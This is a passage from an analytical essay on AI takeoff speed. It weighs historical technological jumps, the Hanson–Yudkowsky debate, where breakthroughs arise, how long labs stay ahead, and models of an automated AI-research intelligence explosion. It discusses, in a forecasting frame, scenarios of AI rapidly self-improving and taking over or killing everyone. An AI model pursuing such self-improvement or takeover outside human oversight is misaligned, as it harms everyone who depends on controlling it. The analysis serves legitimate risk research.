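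Sempere guessed that about a third of his twelve big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would leave 4 technologies out of 50, or roughly 10 per cent with generous rounding. A researcher from the AI Impacts project compared the two lists and found eight technologies on both. Sempere had scored seven of those as plausibly big jumps, but AI Impacts had confirmed only three. At that rate, about five of Sempere's twelve would pass, which is close to his guess, though eight technologies is a very small sample.

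### Why these figures are not base rates for AI

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of sudden progress, some by offering a reward, and studied the ones with usable data. Because this selection favors jumps, the group treats its results as a loose upper limit on how common they are in similar trends. Sempere's list avoids most of this bias but relies on his own impressions, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many.

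The results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. A ship took more than a week, so the telegraph was much faster for a short message, but a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The steamship *Great Eastern* was a jump of about 400 years if one expected ships to grow exponentially. British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and extending their actual curve shrinks the jump to 11 or 13 years.

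Even the Wright brothers' flight counts as a jump in one survey but not in the other. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, scored it as a big jump. AI Impacts' airspeed records begin in 1903, the year of the flight, so there was no earlier trend for it to break. The only jump in those records came in 1956 and equaled 19 years of progress at the previous rate.

The writer Gwern concluded from cases like these that the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is almost useless for thinking about AI risk. In hindsight, somebody can usually find a measure that rose smoothly. But the effects of progress can still reach people outside a field suddenly, even if specialists have watched a number rise for years. Gwern illustrated this by asking whether progress in large ships looked continuous to the Aztecs.

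Effort probably matters too, since jumps may be easy to produce where nobody has been trying very hard. Grace lists this as an open question, but the study has some evidence for it. Sixteen of the trends measured product features that are useful but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all the others. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, and they had only two jumps in total, neither large.

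AI Impacts had earlier given a reason to expect this pattern. If a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres a second, manufacturers will spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed may therefore jump without a jump in the gun's value for its price. Similarly, nuclear weapons raised explosive energy per unit of weight by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same energy.

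This supports Hanson, because companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more generally useful, and broad measures like general usefulness seldom jump. But the comparison with nuclear weapons also shows the limits of his argument. A bomb can change a war without being cost-effective, and an AI could likewise be dangerous because of one ability, even if its overall economic value rose smoothly.

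Hanson relies most on breadth, which is harder to test. Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow technologies and found a big jump in 24 per cent of each group. This may not contradict Hanson's claim, which is about a field's total progress, because Sempere may have counted a whole broad field as having a jump when only one part of it did.

### What produced the ten large and robust jumps, and who was behind them

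| Event | What jumped | Size in years | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | The Egyptian state |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel and private investors |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A company led by the businessman Cyrus Field |
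| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Field again, with a new company |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | The German military |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Two airmen, John Alcock and Arthur Brown, in a modified bomber |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | A public port authority |
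| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 | The US government |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | The Soviet government |
| YBCO, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | University physicists |

Several of these jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. But aeroplanes could not compete with liners until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, which took until 1919. They had been getting faster for sixteen years by then, so Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

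The missile of 1957 was a similar case. Rockets had been improving gradually, but a missile that coasts for most of its flight must reach about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic, so any that crossed had to be far faster than an aeroplane. Grace points out that someone following the progress of rockets could have predicted the jump.

These two cases weaken step 2 of the argument for not focusing on the labs. The research behind them was largely incremental, yet it produced two of the ten jumps that AI Impacts judged both large and robust. The two telegraph cables are arguably similar cases, since telegraphs already worked on land. But if people can see a threshold coming, they have some of the warning that Hanson counts on.

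New science was important in two other cases, nuclear weapons and superconductors. The pyramid, the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun seem to have depended more on somebody's willingness to build something enormous. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and apparently no one built a larger ship for about forty years. The Germans seem to have wanted the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians, and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

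Governments or public bodies were behind five of the ten events, and most of the others needed a lot of private capital. Field had made his money in paper and was an outsider to telegraphy, but he had to raise large sums and start new companies to lay his cables. The superconductor teams come closest to the small research group that Byrnes imagines, but Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller made the first discovery at a laboratory of IBM, one of the world's largest technology companies. University groups under Paul Chu and Maw-Kuen Wu then discovered YBCO.

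This gives little support to the idea that jumps usually come from obscure outsiders. But the list is weighted towards large organisations, because many of its measures concern ships, buildings and weapons that only the rich or powerful could build. A new learning algorithm might cost much less to develop, as the new superconductors did.

The record also suggests how much time people would have after the first signs of a new technology. Rick Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found that first versions are nearly always poor. Alcock and Brown crash-landed in Ireland at the end of the first nonstop transatlantic flight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed within weeks. Korzekwa considers nuclear weapons the clearest exception, because the Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little material to spare for tests.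 He thinks a multi-billion-dollar state effort could make the first version of a new AI capability dangerous too.

Progress after a first version is often fast. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years before 1945, but every six months on average in the fifteen years after the invention of the laser. Grace noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation. Korzekwa gives a chance of about 50 per cent that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong. If the patterns hold for AI, a poor first version would give people some warning, but they might have much less time to act than Hanson's plan to save now and spend later requires.

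### Rare for a technology, but negligible for AI?

Hanson has never put the chance of a local takeoff at zero. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), he says that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each "quite rare". A classic local takeoff would need all three. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be 0.1 per cent. But one reader suggested that the first two tend to go together, since an AI that can improve itself would probably also advance quickly. If they always occurred together, the chance of all three would be 1 per cent.

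Sempere's figures give a rough estimate of the chance of a large jump in AI from any source. He started with a 10 per cent chance that a technology ever has a large and robust jump and, if it does, a chance of about 1 per cent a year. Over twenty years, that comes to a little under 2 per cent. For AI he raised these figures to about 30 per cent and 2 per cent a year, which gives about 10 per cent over twenty years, though he said he had not raised them in a principled way. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may remain so far apart because of differences in their starting beliefs rather than in their beliefs about AI.

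Most people would not ignore a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that could kill them, but a large jump need not be a disaster. If an AI suddenly became much better at diagnosing cancer, that would count as a jump, and hardly anyone would worry about it.

Measuring jumps in years also works poorly for a field that moves as fast as AI. A commenter on Sempere's post calculated that if a secret American project had spent about a trillion dollars on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, it would have been less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power, short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. By Greenblatt's more recent figure, two years of progress equal a 400-fold increase in effective compute, so ten years equal an increase of about ten trillion times. An AI project could get dangerously far ahead of its rivals with a tiny fraction of that increase. The historical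 rate of ten-year or hundred-year jumps is therefore weak evidence of how likely such a lead is.

We can learn even less from the historical record about the chance of a fast takeoff without a jump. In November 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported two estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion will make AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects full automation to take until about 2040, put it at around 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write AI Impacts' study of historical jumps, put it at more than 50 per cent.

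## The view that a leading lab could make the decisive breakthrough

Someone could agree with Hanson that jumps are rare and still expect the next one to come from a leading lab. The labs look for new methods as well as refining old ones. They have more computing power than almost anyone else, they hire many of the field's best researchers, and they can keep a discovery secret for a while. These advantages would also help a lab that adopted someone else's idea.

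### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky thought he had seen a small version of this in October 2017, when Google's DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo learned partly from human experts' games and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero had a single network, learned only by playing against itself, and was better than any human after three days.

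In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson. DeepMind got a stronger program by discarding all the knowledge Go players had built up over centuries, whereas Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than architecture. In about two years, Go programs had gone from no match for professionals to far beyond them, without any recursive self-improvement.

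DeepMind was also far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky gave two possible reasons why other companies might be unable to build the same program. Google had special AI chips that were not generally available, and DeepMind had rare expertise in making known ideas work. A rich company is much more likely to have these advantages than the team in a basement he had imagined in 2011.

Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task. Computer scientists had already found many simple tools that are superhuman at something, such as sorting lists, but they still had to combine these tools in complicated ways to solve most problems. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. He said the complexity of systems that are both powerful and broad would be better evidence, and in 2017 the human brain was arguably the only example.

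LLMs now provide some of that evidence, and it doesn't clearly favour either man. They do many tasks with one fairly simple architecture, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that checks the two men's old predictions, gives Hanson the better record on two points. He expected AI developers to settle on similar designs, so that an improvement in one project would help the others, and most of them now use the transformer. He also gave more weight to computing power, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's.

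If computing power matters a lot, a takeoff is more likely to start at a leading lab than in a basement. But if improvements spread easily, no lab will stay ahead for long. Computer Go illustrates both points. In May 2018, seven months after DeepMind's paper, Facebook released a superhuman program that used the same method, and volunteers were building another by pooling their home computers. The method had spread quickly, but it still required a lot of hardware. Facebook trained its program on about 2,000 graphics chips.

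### Who found the important methods, and what they cost

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he asked how much computing power people need to improve the methods behind LLMs. He listed 36 innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. All 36 concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, he added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments.

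Many of the innovations took surprisingly little computation. About half took no more than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and about half would have needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight graphics chips. A single H100 at full speed could do this in eleven hours.

The table gives Barnett's figures for seven of the innovations. The last row is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which learned by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. The last column names a rival that used or matched the advance and gives the delay after publication or release.

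| Advance | Origin | Authors | Operations | Later use by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | 8 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | OpenAI's first GPT, 12 months |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting a model during training, 2017 | University of Freiburg | 2 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | OpenAI's first GPT, 7 months |
| Rotary embedding, a way to represent word order, 2021 | Zhuiyi, a Chinese start-up | 6 | 1 × 10²⁰ | Google's PaLM, 14 months |
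| Chinchilla, a rule for balancing model size and data, 2022 | DeepMind | 22 | 1 × 10²³ | Meta's first Llama, 11 months |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run the transformer's central step, 2022 | Mainly Stanford University | 5 | 6 × 10²⁰ | Meta's first Llama, 9 months |
| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several words ahead, 2024 | Meta | 5 | 4 × 10²³ | DeepSeek-V3, 8 months |
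| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory, 2024 | DeepSeek | Over 100, for the whole model | 2 × 10²³ | Moonshot's Kimi K2, 14 months |
| o1, 2024 | OpenAI | Over 100, for the whole model | Not published | DeepSeek-R1, 4 months |

Outsiders can find methods that the leading labs use. Google, which had invented the transformer, adopted a Chinese start-up's way of representing word order. But outsiders did much better with ideas that took little compute than with those that took a lot. Of Barnett's 36 innovations, 18 took fewer than 10²¹ operations. Universities produced six of those, but only one of the 18 that took more.

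Expensive innovations are becoming the norm. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computation a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold. The cost of a typical one therefore nearly doubled each year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median one will use about 10²⁴ operations. Ten H100s, which Byrnes thinks might be enough hardware for a superintelligence, would need at least three years to perform that many.

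An innovation that takes little total computation can still be hard to develop without many chips. Nine of the innovations used almost no computation overall, but most of them are ways of spreading work across many chips, so researchers need many chips to test them. One required hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

These figures probably understate how much the labs' computing power helps them. Barnett could count only the experiments that researchers published, so he missed the failures. He also points out that testing whether an idea still works in a large model often takes much more computation than the original experiments did. A small group might therefore have the right idea but be unable to tell it apart from many others that look just as good in small models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that developers with more computing power can run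 more experiments to check their ideas.

Barnett expects, however, that researchers with few chips would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner, and he concludes that limits on computing power alone probably would not slow the improvement of algorithms dramatically. His list also contains only methods that ended up in LLMs, so it gives little evidence of how much computing power it would take to discover a different kind of AI.

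### How much of this came from the leading labs?

Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations, but many of those companies are not leading labs. They include the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft and several small firms. Going by where the researchers worked, only eight of the innovations came from Google or OpenAI, and none came from Anthropic.

The most recent of those eight dates from May 2023. It is much more likely that the labs stopped publishing better ways to pretrain their models than that they stopped finding them. Barnett warns that his list leaves out whatever the closed labs have developed for their own use. It also favours the companies whose models he studied, because developers tend to cite their own work. For example, five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

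So we can't tell from the public record how many important methods the leading labs discover today. It does show that they discovered some of the biggest ones in the past, including the transformer, through exploratory research. This is a problem for step 3 of the argument, which says that the labs do incremental research. Most of their work may be incremental, but a few people doing other kinds of research would be enough to discover an important method.

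### Small teams and large organisations

There is also a well-known finding that seems to favour outsiders. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They measured how far each one displaced the work before it:

disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and C is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means people have stopped going back to the older work, and a score near −1 means the paper mainly built on that work.

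The 2017 draft *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* reported that a single author was as likely as a team of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72 per cent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Disruption scores fell steadily as teams grew, and about two-thirds of this effect remained among papers by the same person in teams of different sizes. The draft also found that large teams often built on the earlier successes of small ones.

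*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, by Junming Huang and Yu Xie (October 2026), challenged the result. Large teams cite more references, and a long reference list automatically lowers the score because later papers are more likely to cite something on it. When Huang and Xie gave papers by large and small teams reference lists of similar length, the pattern reversed. They then proposed a new index, calculated one reference at a time. On this index, the average score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

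Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) soon replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new index gives high scores to papers that plainly built on earlier discoveries. Their example is a Nobel Prize-winning paper from 1995, which described making an exotic state of matter out of sodium soon after another team had made it out of rubidium. The old index gives this paper −0.55 and the new one gives it +0.61. Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that large teams were still more likely to produce work that strongly built on what came before.

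That reply supports only half of the original claim. It shows that large teams do more of the work that builds on earlier discoveries, but this does not prove that small teams do more of the work at the other extreme. The dispute is also hard to apply to AI, because Wu and colleagues found consistent exceptions in fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, and their data did not cover conference papers.

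Even if small teams do make the more disruptive discoveries, they can work inside large companies, where they have the freedom of a small group and access to the company's hardware. Eight people at Google wrote the transformer paper. Five people at Meta wrote the paper on multi-token prediction, which used more computation than any other innovation on Barnett's list.

Evans concluded that funders should act like venture capitalists. UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* quotes his advice to back many small, largely disconnected efforts and expect most of them to fail. A rich lab can afford to do this internally, but commercial pressure may push its small teams towards safe projects instead. In the 2017 draft, small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, and the researchers suspected that cautious reviewers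 might be part of the reason.

### How long could a lab stay ahead?

A breakthrough gives a lab much less of an advantage if everybody else has it a week later. The best public evidence on how quickly others catch up comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers take the best open model's score on a test and measure how long ago a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, first reached that score.

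*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the LLM writer Sebastian Raschka, compares open models with leading closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a score that one of Anthropic's models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, from Amazon, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026.

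Other tests suggest a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, even by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. But some private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions can be slightly worse.

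It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. The same analysis found that it had widened since January 2025. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) put the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months.

If a fast takeoff took eight weeks, a company four months behind would still be two months from starting its own when the leader's ended, even though a four-month gap is small in most industries. Improvements do spread between projects, as Hanson argued, but they would have to spread much faster than they do now to prevent a fast takeoff from being local.

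The lag behind a secret breakthrough could be even longer. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Developers of open models can also train them on the answers of closed models, a technique called distillation, but only after a lab gives people access. A lab that kept its strongest model private would deny its rivals both those answers and the knowledge that such a model was possible.

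OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model, and DeepSeek released a model that matched it about four months later. This suggests that keeping a training method secret does not delay rivals for long once they can see the result. But press reports had described a reasoning project at OpenAI in November 2023. If that project led to o1, OpenAI was about fourteen months ahead of DeepSeek, and for most of that time few outsiders knew much about the project.

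A leading lab's closest competitors are the other leading labs, which trail it by much less than the developers of open models do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model that scored about 156 on Epoch AI's general index of ability, all within eight weeks between February and April 2026. Their unreleased models may differ more in ability, but a lab would have to pull ahead of competitors with similar staff and hardware before it could overtake the whole world.

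That makes a local takeoff harder, but it doesn't make a fast one less likely. If one lab found a far better learning method and the others copied it within a few weeks, a fast takeoff could still follow. It would have started with lab research, so step 4 would be false.

### Where an idea is born and where it becomes dangerous

Google researchers introduced the transformer in the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need", but the best-known products based on it came from OpenAI almost six years later. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 500,000 times as much computation as the paper's experiments. Thousands of people could have afforded to test the idea, but hardly anyone could have afforded to build GPT-4.

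The labs have also taken up discoveries made by outsiders. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, including Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, an image-recognition network that they trained on graphics chips in about a week. Its success set off the present boom in neural networks. Within months Google had bought the company the researchers had formed, and large companies spent the next decade building on their discovery.

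Christiano expects something similar if another technique ever replaces deep learning. Like Greenblatt, he thinks new methods usually start out poor, and that with this much money in the field, people notice a promising method and invest in it well before it takes the lead. When an advance does seem to come from nowhere, the cause is increasingly a big private project whose developers saw gradual progress but kept it quiet, so it looks like a jump only to the public. On this view, a leading lab is the most likely source of a nasty surprise, even if the lab's own results improve without a jump.

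This pattern depends on the new method needing a lot of computing power, but Byrnes estimates that a brain-like AI would need only about 2 × 10²² operations. If he is right, others could use the method without a leading lab's extra hardware.

Greenblatt's objection leads to a very different figure. If a human lifetime takes 3 × 10²³ operations and the first version of such an AI needs a thousand times as many, it would need 3 × 10²⁶, or about four or five times Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Only a few companies could supply that much computation. A small group might publish the idea, but the first dangerous AI would have to come from one of those companies.

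The two figures differ by a factor of 15,000, and nobody can measure the efficiency of a method that does not exist yet. But the history of technology supports Greenblatt's view, since first versions are nearly always poor. The history of LLMs also gives it some support, because the transformer was cheap to invent and became powerful only after heavy spending. However, LLMs are only one example, and they belong to the family of methods that Byrnes thinks is unusually wasteful.

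In the table, rivals took between four and fourteen months to use or match an advance. If Byrnes's new method took close to two years, the most he allows, and its inventors published their early results, the leading labs could have time to try it on far more chips and overtake the inventors.

Leading labs would play no part in a fast takeoff only if outsiders invented a method that was cheap to use from the start, and either its inventors kept it secret or it worked too quickly for anyone to react. This could happen, but an outside discovery that was expensive to use, or that took a year or more to mature, would probably reach a leading lab before it became dangerous.

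## The view that gradual lab research could speed itself up

If a fast takeoff can happen without a breakthrough, it matters much less who would make one. Paul Christiano has argued since 2018 that AI will transform the world through many small improvements, and that this could take only a few years. Other researchers have since worked out how gradual research at the labs might speed itself up. If they are right, step 1 of the argument is false.

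### Christiano's case and Yudkowsky's objections

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be useful enough to change the world, so developers would have a strong reason not to wait for the better one. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would transform it, and earned six months of enormous profits. By the same reasoning, Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it.

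Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. AI Impacts looked for historical exceptions to a general version of this pattern, in which output doubled in some number of years without having doubled earlier in four times as many. It found an apparent exception between 4000 and 3000 BC and a likely one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception. This record favours Christiano's view, although estimates of prehistoric output are very rough and no earlier technology could do its own research.

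In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay point by point. He agreed that people can always find a precursor in hindsight, but he denied that the precursor must come years earlier or have a comparable effect. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

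Yudkowsky relied most on the example of human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano explained that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for being good at technology, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that a fairly small change had still turned a chimpanzee-like brain into one that could master nuclear physics, so developers might also come across a small change with a huge effect.

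A reader of the 2018 essay raised a harder version of this problem, pointing out that ordinary people are much worse at inventing technology than the mathematician John von Neumann was, though their brains are about the same size. Christiano compared the gap to four standard deviations in running speed, or about 50 per cent. Cars took roughly eight years to raise the land speed record by that much, and if information technology improves ten times as fast, the same gain would take about ten months. He admitted that these numbers seemed to undermine his point, and he no longer thought much of the analogy.

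Yudkowsky also expected the economic test to fail. He thought growth would stay at around 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone, because regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AIs from transforming the economy. An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would barely speed up vaccination, since design is no longer the main cause of delay. Such delays are a good reason to doubt that a four-year doubling of world output must come first. They are not evidence that AI itself will jump, because it could improve steadily inside the labs while output hardly changed.

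Christiano was right that companies would invest heavily in advance. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the leading AI companies are spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

Yudkowsky's last major objection compared feedback in AI self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. If each split causes 0.999 more on average, the reaction dies out, and if it causes 1.001, the reaction grows. He therefore thought AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come a month or even an hour before AI that is great at it, and he saw no reason to expect a gap of five years. Models of automated AI research have a similar threshold, though crossing it need not have such sudden effects.

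### How the loop works

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed a process in which AI systems do research that makes AI software more efficient. The same chips can then do more AI research, which improves the software further. "Software" here covers everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model. Better chips would help too, but they usually take years to design and manufacture, whereas a lab can use better software almost at once.

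AI could give leading companies a far larger research workforce than the thousands of people they employ now. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Full automation is still some way off, though Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its AI did 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level supervision.

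Good ideas also get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger, and researchers express this with a number called r:

r = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of cumulative research effort

Cumulative effort means all the research done so far. Suppose that AI does all the research, that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency, and that working in parallel makes none of them less productive. Suppose also that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

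If r is 2, doubling all the research done so far would double efficiency twice. To double efficiency once, the total only has to grow 1.41-fold (the square root of 2). Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But twice as many researchers are doing it, so each doubling takes only about 0.71 times as long as the last.

If r is 0.5, the total has to quadruple for efficiency to double once. Each doubling then takes four times as much research as the last, and a workforce that has merely doubled needs twice as long to do it. For any value of r, the rule is:

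time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Third | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 6 months | 48 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 6 months | 96 months |
| All five | 16.9 months | 30 months | 186 months |

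With r = 2, the doubling times never add up to more than about 20 months, however many doublings there are. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. The first four take over 15 months, and the other six together take four and a half.

No single step in this fast case is a jump. The second doubling takes less than two months less than the first, and the later reductions are even smaller. At the initial pace, all ten doublings would have taken only five years, half of AI Impacts' minimum for a jump. They could consist entirely of the small improvements that, according to steps 2 and 3, make lab research irrelevant to a fast takeoff.

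Twenty months is too long for a fast takeoff, but that figure assumes the first doubling takes six months. When r is 2, all the doublings together take about 3.4 times as long as the first. If the first took two months, the rest would follow within another five.

*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares progress of this kind to Mount Everest. The height never changes much from one millimetre to the next, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it". The post discusses an earlier forecast by Davidson, who expected about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do them all. He expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, and only this final year would be the takeoff itself.

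### How large is r?

Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

These estimates come from limited data. Nobody knows exactly how much research effort went into past improvements, and researchers have to decide whose effort to count. If they count only the leading labs, they leave out universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the estimated growth in total effort for the same improvement in software, so the estimate of r would be higher.

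The published analyses are also less independent than they look. Eth and Davidson's paper and a later simulation, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, both draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. The simulation also assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. It then holds computing power constant, so software has to improve twice as fast as before to keep overall progress at its old rate.

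The difference between an r of 1.2 and 1.9 greatly affects how much software must improve before progress speeds up. In the simple model above, an r of 1.9 makes progress ten times as fast after about seven doublings of efficiency, a gain of roughly 130-fold. With an r of 1.2, it takes about twenty doublings, or a millionfold gain, and software might reach its limits before then.

The human brain gives a very rough idea of how much more efficient AI software could become. By the earlier estimates for brain-like AI, training GPT-5 took about 220 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. Software that learned as efficiently as the brain would be nearly eight doublings ahead of GPT-5, which is just enough for the tenfold speed-up if r is 1.9. If r is 1.2, AI would have to become thousands of times more efficient than the brain, which may be possible but can't be inferred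 from the brain's example.

An r above 1 today may also fall later. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that a few generations of gains do not imply sustained acceleration. Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor is therefore only partly right. Crossing the threshold changes the eventual outcome, but the first few doublings look almost the same whether r is slightly above 1 or slightly below it.

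### Would the labs run short of computing power for experiments?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a lab suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this problem is by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which is how readily labs substitute one for the other when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, extra AI researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits how much they can achieve. In the second case, an intelligence explosion could happen only if ideas became so much easier to find as algorithms improved that human researchers alone could cause one. Whitfill and Wu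 consider this fairly implausible.

They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs used much more of it per employee. A simple model gave an elasticity of 2.58, so a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing power went with a rise of about 2.6 per cent in computing power per employee. An elasticity that high would mean that research labour could replace computing power easily enough to allow an intelligence explosion.

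Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments almost as large as the biggest training runs. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, because models have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

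The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power most of the labs used for research. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This is a particular problem for the second model, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed.

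AI researchers might also get more out of each chip. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of a full training run predicts the result accurately, a lab can run a thousand experiments with the computation needed for one full run. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed, but AI that was better than people at designing small experiments would increase it. Barnett's finding that many LLM innovations took little computation somewhat supports this reply, though the typical amount has been rising quickly.

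Experiments are only one use of a lab's chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists shortages of computing power for training new models and for running the AI researchers. A lab that gave more chips to its AI researchers would have fewer left for testing their ideas, unless it could buy more.

### Data and tasks that resist automation

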